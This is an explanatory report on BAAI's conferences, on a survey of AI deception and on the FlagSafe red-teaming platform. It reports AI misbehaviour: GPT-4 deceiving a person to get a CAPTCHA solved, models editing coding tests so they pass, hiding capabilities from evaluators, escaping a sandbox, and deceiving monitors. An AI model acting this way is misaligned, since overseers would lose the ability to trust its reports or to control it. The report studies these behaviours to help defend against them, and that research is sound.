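Foreign scientists still came to the conference after the listing. Yoshua Bengio, one of the main scientists behind IDAIS, gave a keynote on 6 June 2025, as did Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In 2026 the guests included people from Meta, Nvidia, Harvard and MIT, according to 环球网. This is unsurprising, because American export rules generally do not cover published research or public talks. They can cover unpublished work, so an American laboratory that wanted to share a confidential test for dangerous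 biological knowledge with BAAI would first have to find out whether it needed a licence. Safety researchers have good reasons to keep some tests private, so the listing could hinder the kind of technical cooperation that the Venice signatories proposed.

Wang did not mention the listing in either of the 2026 interviews. He told Shell Finance that BAAI faced "resource constraints", but he was comparing it with richer companies. The institute develops FlagOS, software that lets AI models run on chips from 18 manufacturers, according to HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026), a condensed version of a longer article. Such software is particularly useful to an organisation that cannot freely buy American chips, whatever BAAI's reason for writing it.

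Beijing Daily listed four themes for the 2025 programme: basic theory, applications, industrial innovation and the sustainable development of AI. Safety would fit most naturally under the last, but that theme could also cover energy use or employment.

### The 2026 conference

More than 10,000 people attended the 2026 conference on 12 and 13 June. Wang opened it with the institute's annual progress report, which covered foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many uses), AI agents, software and hardware, and open-source work. Safety was not among the headings in Barchart's release, although BAAI had launched FlagSafe a month earlier. Jia (贾, 2026) reported in *智源研究院院长王仲远：AI正从“预测Token”迈向“预测状态”* that Wang's main message was AI's shift from predicting the next token to predicting the next state.

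The part of the report most relevant to catastrophic risk was one of four new agents. HyperAI Super Neural describes it as a tool that combines computer simulation with laboratory tests to discover the risks of harmful proteins. It could help a company that makes DNA to order recognise a dangerous request. An attacker could also use it to find out which proteins to make, so BAAI would have to be careful about who gets access. Wang's recorded comments were about a different agent, which reads MRI scans of the heart. According to Zheng (郑, 2026), in *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*, he said that it diagnosed heart disease as accurately as the leading specialists at Beijing's Anzhen Hospital and could bring their skill to local clinics.

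BAAI listed AI safety among the conference's topics, along with others such as education and the token economy. In 2023 it had devoted a full day to the risks of AGI. 环球网's closing report highlights three forums on agents, three on robots and world models, and new ones on neuroscience and education. It does not mention a safety forum, but it covers fewer than half of the 25 sessions, so there may well have been one.

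Safety came up at the opening ceremony in a talk by a guest, Whitfield Diffie, who won the Turing Award for helping to invent public-key cryptography. According to HyperAI Super Neural, the talk was called "Security For AI Agents", and Diffie recommended formal methods and stronger confinement. Formal methods are mathematical proofs that a program has a certain property, for example that it never sends a password to an outside address. They work only for properties that someone can define exactly, which rules out "never misleads its user". Confinement limits what an agent can reach, so it offers some protection even when nobody understands how the agent makes its decisions, although the OpenAI model that alarmed Zhang escaped from its sandbox a month after the talk.

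During the same visit, according to Liu (2026) in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*, Diffie called cryptography the most rigorously developed area of information security and thought AI could help to test it. He predicted that by 2050 or earlier machines would do everything and people would be unable to manage without them. In a conversation with Li Chaozhuo, an AI security researcher at BAAI, he was optimistic, saying that people and AI would come to understand each other better. Li could reasonably have objected that people who cannot manage without a system will find it very hard to switch off.

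Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Sutton, spoke by video about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. According to Liu, Barto thought the method would be central to autonomous AI that improves itself. HyperAI Super Neural, but not Liu, reported that he also warned about badly specified rewards. A system learns to obtain the reward, which may differ from what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for each gram of dust it collects can do very well by emptying its bag on the floor and collecting the dust again. A more capable system will find more of these shortcuts. Barto's warning therefore counts against LeCun's confidence, at the 2023 conference, in objectives that engineers write.

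Later, Wang joined a panel on foundation models with Zhu Jun and Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua, Luo Fuli of Xiaomi and Bo An of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They discussed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which then does the same. According to Barchart, the participants agreed that self-evolving AI "may become a catalyst for future advances in AI". Wang could support research on supervised self-improvement without contradicting the Beijing red lines, which rule out only self-improvement without human approval. BAAI's release attributes the view to the panel as a whole and does not mention human approval.

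## From 2025: the survey of AI deception and the FlagSafe platform

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a long survey from November 2025 on AI systems that mislead people, lists a Zhongyuan Wang among its senior advisers. He is very probably BAAI's president, since at least five of the ten other advisers, including Huang Tiejun, Zhang Hongjiang and Andrew Yao, had signed one of the same IDAIS statements. His listed affiliation, Peking University, leaves some doubt, but no adviser is listed under BAAI, and Huang, its chairman, also appears under Peking University.

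Wang advised on the survey, but that does not make him an author of its claims. Seven people led the project or were its core contributors, five of them from Peking University, and none of the many other contributors lists BAAI as an affiliation. Chen and colleagues do not explain what the advisers did, so Wang may have commented on drafts or only lent his name. The survey is best treated as Peking University's work, with outside help, rather than as BAAI research.

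### What counts as deception

Chen and colleagues take a functional definition of deception from the study of animal signals. Under this definition, a harmless hoverfly with a wasp's stripes deceives a bird if the bird leaves it alone, whatever the fly intends. This avoids the question of whether an AI system misleads people on purpose, as the ordinary meaning of deception requires. Nobody can yet check whether an AI system has purposes, and the reasoning it writes out may not be what produced its answer.

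In their definition, a signaller sends a signal *Y* to a receiver at time *t*. The receiver forms a belief *X* and takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. The action *A* brings the signaller an actual or potential benefit.
2. The action is a rational response for a receiver who holds the belief *X*.
3. The belief *X* conflicts with what the signaller itself believes.

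Suppose a shop trains its chatbot to sell as much as possible, and a customer asks it whether a vacuum cleaner is quiet. The chatbot has measurements showing that the machine is loud, but replies that owners love how quiet it is, and the customer buys it. The first condition holds because the chatbot's training rewards sales. The second holds because buying the machine makes sense for someone who wants a quiet one and believes this one is quiet. The third holds because the customer's belief contradicts the chatbot's measurements.

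If the chatbot had no measurements and made up a reassuring decibel figure, that would be a hallucination: content with no basis in the system's sources. Chen and colleagues would still call it an error if it happened to produce a sale. It becomes deception if the system exploits the error consistently. They suggest three signs: the false claim becomes more frequent when the reward for it is larger, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver does. A tester could raise the reward for a sale and count how often the chatbot says "quiet", repeat the conversation with hundreds of simulated customers, then substitute an honest answer and see whether they still buy. The two faults need different fixes, because better data may stop a chatbot from inventing decibel figures, but the deceptive chatbot already has the right data.

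The third condition is the hardest to apply. Chen and colleagues want to define deception without referring to intentions, but they still compare the receiver's belief with the signaller's. In the example, the measurements stand in for the signaller's belief. A language model often has no such file, so researchers have to estimate what it "believes" from its internal activity. The survey is also inconsistent about whether the receiver's belief must be false. Its summary defines deception as causing false beliefs, but under the formal condition the receiver's belief may be true. If a chatbot wrongly believed the vacuum cleaner was loud and told the customer it was quiet, the formal condition would still count this as deception, even though the customer's belief would be true.

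This is far broader than the red line on deception that Wang signed in Beijing, which covers only systems that mislead their designers or regulators about the other red lines. Both the chatbot and one that flatters its users to win better ratings would be deceptive without crossing that line.

### Incentive, capability and trigger

Chen and colleagues adapted their explanation of deception from models of workplace fraud. An accountant might steal because she has debts, knows how to alter the books and finds the auditor away. They argue that an AI system similarly deceives when an incentive, a capability and a trigger coincide.

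Incentives to deceive come from training. A model may pick up manipulation from the advertising and propaganda in its training text. Developers may also reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, robotic hands learned to block the camera so that they seemed to have grasped an object. In the most serious case, a model adopts a goal of its own and keeps pursuing it after the reward is gone. Chen and colleagues compare a student who copies homework for a good grade with one who has made an A+ the goal itself and cheats on the final exam.

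The capabilities the survey describes are perceiving, planning and performing. The chatbot has to notice that the customer dislikes noise, work out that honesty would lose the sale and write something persuasive. Faking good behaviour in a safety test takes more capability, because the model must recognise the test and stay consistent until it ends.

Triggers arise when people use the system. Supervisors may see only part of what the system does, or it may encounter situations unlike those in training. It may also come under pressure from a user's wishes, a rival system or a threat to shut it down. A customer who says "I really hope it's quiet" applies mild pressure of this kind.

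According to Chen and colleagues, deception occurs only when all three factors are present. Removing any one of them should therefore be enough to prevent it, but they insist that developers tackle all three together. This makes sense if developers cannot completely remove any of them. They probably cannot, because a useful assistant needs most of the capabilities that deception requires, and nobody can foresee every situation. The theory also seems hard to refute. If a model deceives, a researcher can nearly always identify a trigger afterwards, and if it does not, the researcher can say that the trigger was missing. A fair test would require measuring all three factors before the model acts.

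### Five levels of risk

The survey ranks the risks by how long people interact with the system and how many of them it affects.

| Level | Risk | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cognitive misleading | GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired so that a person would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots |
| 2 | Strategic manipulation | A chatbot keeps agreeing with a user until the user's false beliefs harden |
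| 3 | Objective misgeneralisation | A model alters accounting entries to evade an audit |
| 4 | Institutional erosion | Fabricated research passes peer review and damages trust in science |
| 5 | Capability concealment with runaway potential | A model hides its abilities and copies itself beyond human oversight |

The fifth level is closest to the catastrophic risks in the IDAIS statements. Chen and colleagues warn that dealing with the lower levels does not guarantee safety at the higher ones. For instance, a company could stop its chatbot from flattering users and still have a model that conceals dangerous knowledge from testers. The boundaries between levels are not very clear, however. One of the survey's first-level examples is a model that hides what it knows about weapons of mass destruction during an evaluation, which seems to belong in the fifth.

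### The proposed remedies

To weaken the incentive, developers can filter the training data or reward each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the result. They can also reward only results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. This last method is not foolproof, since the survey also describes models that passed coding tests by changing the tests.

The remedies for capability restrict what a model can do with its abilities. Developers can give it only the tools a task requires, run its code in a sandbox and monitor its written reasoning. To counter triggers, testers can look before release for situations that set off deception, and filters can check inputs and outputs after release. Auditors can search for hidden goals in the training data, in conversations with the model and in its internal workings.

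All of this depends on detecting deception, which remains difficult. Testers can examine a model's answers, for example by having another model cross-examine it. They can also study its internal activity, which may represent the truth even when the answer is false. One monitor of internal activity detected harmful cases with 96% accuracy, but another method failed in up to 89.2% of cases when attacked. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single method is robust enough against deception that adapts. Monitoring can make the problem worse if a model learns to deceive the monitor.

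The survey recommends that institutions support the technical work through independent audits, controls built into hardware, and reports that outsiders can verify cryptographically. Otherwise, a developer could prove in the laboratory that a model does not flatter users, then release it where nobody could check. These proposals are close to those in the Venice statement.

### Whether deception comes with intelligence

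The survey claims that deception is the "shadow" of intelligence and inherently accompanies advanced reasoning. According to the caption of one diagram, developers cannot remove deception without damaging a model's core intelligence.

Several experiments support a weaker version of this. In simple signalling games, Taylor and Bergen found that models deceived without being told to, and did so more when deception benefited them and when the models were more capable. More capable models also showed stronger deception in games like *Among Us*, where some players hide their identity from the rest. Another study found that models that were better at reasoning and following instructions could construct more coherent deceptions.

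Some of these results are unsurprising, since a more capable model is better at most things, including lying, and players of *Among Us* are supposed to lie. The signalling games are better evidence because nobody asked the models to deceive, but they are still very different from ordinary use.

Chen and colleagues also report a contrary result. The deception rate was 4.8% for OpenAI's o3 and 2.1% for its successor, GPT-5-thinking, a generally stronger model. They attribute the drop to systematic monitoring of the model's written reasoning. However, one pair of models from 2025 is not enough to settle the matter, and the lower rate might partly reflect better concealment, since monitoring can miss some deception.

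The survey also discusses a critique by Summerfield and colleagues, who question the evidence that models deceive at all. They compare research on AI scheming to the ape-language projects of the 1970s, in which researchers relied on anecdotes and read human traits into animals. Artificial tests can also exaggerate the problem. If a short prompt mentions that an engineer has a secret, a model may use the secret simply because that detail seems to be there for a reason.

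The strong claim would be doubtful if increasingly capable models deceived no more often than their predecessors in the same tests, provided they could not recognise the tests. It would also fail if developers removed deception without lowering a model's scores in mathematics or programming. Hubinger and colleagues planted deceptive behaviour in models and found it very hard to train away, which is evidence that deception can persist but does not show that intelligence depends on it. Chen and colleagues write that honesty should be something a model can learn and others can verify, which would be a strange goal if the caption were literally true.

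### FlagSafe

BAAI's own role is clearer in FlagSafe, the large-model safety platform it released in May 2026. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) lists six partners: Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Beihang University, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Institute of Information Engineering and the Institute of Computing Technology. Other Chinese institutions also took part.

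The platform brings together research projects in three areas: red teaming, defences built by "blue teams", and white-box research into what happens inside a model. Findings in one area can help the other two. A red team might discover that a model answers questions about dangerous chemicals more cautiously when the prompt looks like an exam. White-box researchers could then look for internal activity that differs between exam-like and ordinary prompts. The blue team could build a monitor to detect that difference, and the red team could attack it. This would be a practical way to study the deception that most worried the Beijing signatories, although Taibo does not report whether FlagSafe's projects work together like this.

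Taibo's notice gives no measurements and does not name the projects or the models they tested. It also does not explain which partner did what, so BAAI's share of the research is unclear. The notice calls FlagSafe the first platform to gather several leading projects of this kind, but this claim is hard to assess without knowing which projects they are. The most useful figures would be how often attacks succeed with and without each defence, and how many harmless requests the defence blocks, since a chatbot could resist every attack by refusing every question.

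Taibo's English text calls FlagSafe a "security" platform. The word is probably a translation of *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", so FlagSafe's projects could deal with leaked data or forbidden content as well as loss of control. The projects overlap with the survey's remedies, and Peking University took part in both efforts, but Taibo does not mention deception.

### Other safety work and the scale of model-building

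FlagEval, BAAI's evaluation platform, would be an obvious place for safety tests, although its original criteria had little to do with safety. Singer and colleagues judge that BAAI has done substantial safety evaluations, which suggests there has been more safety testing since then, but they give no test results.

Chen and colleagues list 19 evaluations of deception and the institution responsible for each. None is credited to BAAI, though its researchers may have contributed to some, since the list names only one institution per test. Anthropic has five, and Peking University, Tsinghua and Fudan have one each. Peking University's test, DeceptionBench, contains 180 cases. It first draws out a model's aims with neutral questions, then puts the model under pressure and checks whether its answers are consistent.

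The agent for identifying harmful proteins is more clearly BAAI's own work. HyperAI Super Neural describes it as combining simulation and laboratory tests in a closed loop. In such a loop, the simulation predicts which proteins may be harmful, the laboratory checks a sample, and the results improve the next predictions. To judge the agent, a DNA supplier would need to know how many dangerous proteins it misses and how many harmless ones it flags. HyperAI Super Neural gives neither number, but it gives results for two of the other three agents. The heart agent scored above 0.93 on AUC, a measure of how well a test separates sick patients from healthy ones, where guessing scores 0.5. The personal assistant cut the cost of processing text by 30%.

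Taibo gives no number of users, chips or tested models for FlagSafe. Figures for BAAI's model-building are much easier to find. Its FlagOS software supports 32 chip models and includes more than 600 operators, the basic computations from which developers build a model. BAAI and its partners have used it to train models on chips from six Chinese manufacturers and on five clusters of about a thousand chips each, according to Huanqiu's *智源研究院携众智 FlagOS 亮相中关村论坛* (2026). They used one of these clusters to train a model with 32 billion parameters that handles several kinds of data. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, one project from FlagOpen, BAAI's open-source initiative, had about 10,700 stars, or bookmarks, in October 2025. The project helps language models look up information.

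These figures are not budgets, so they cannot show how close BAAI comes to spending a third on safety, as three of its leaders called for in 2024. Some imbalance is natural, because BAAI had been building large models for years before it released FlagSafe.
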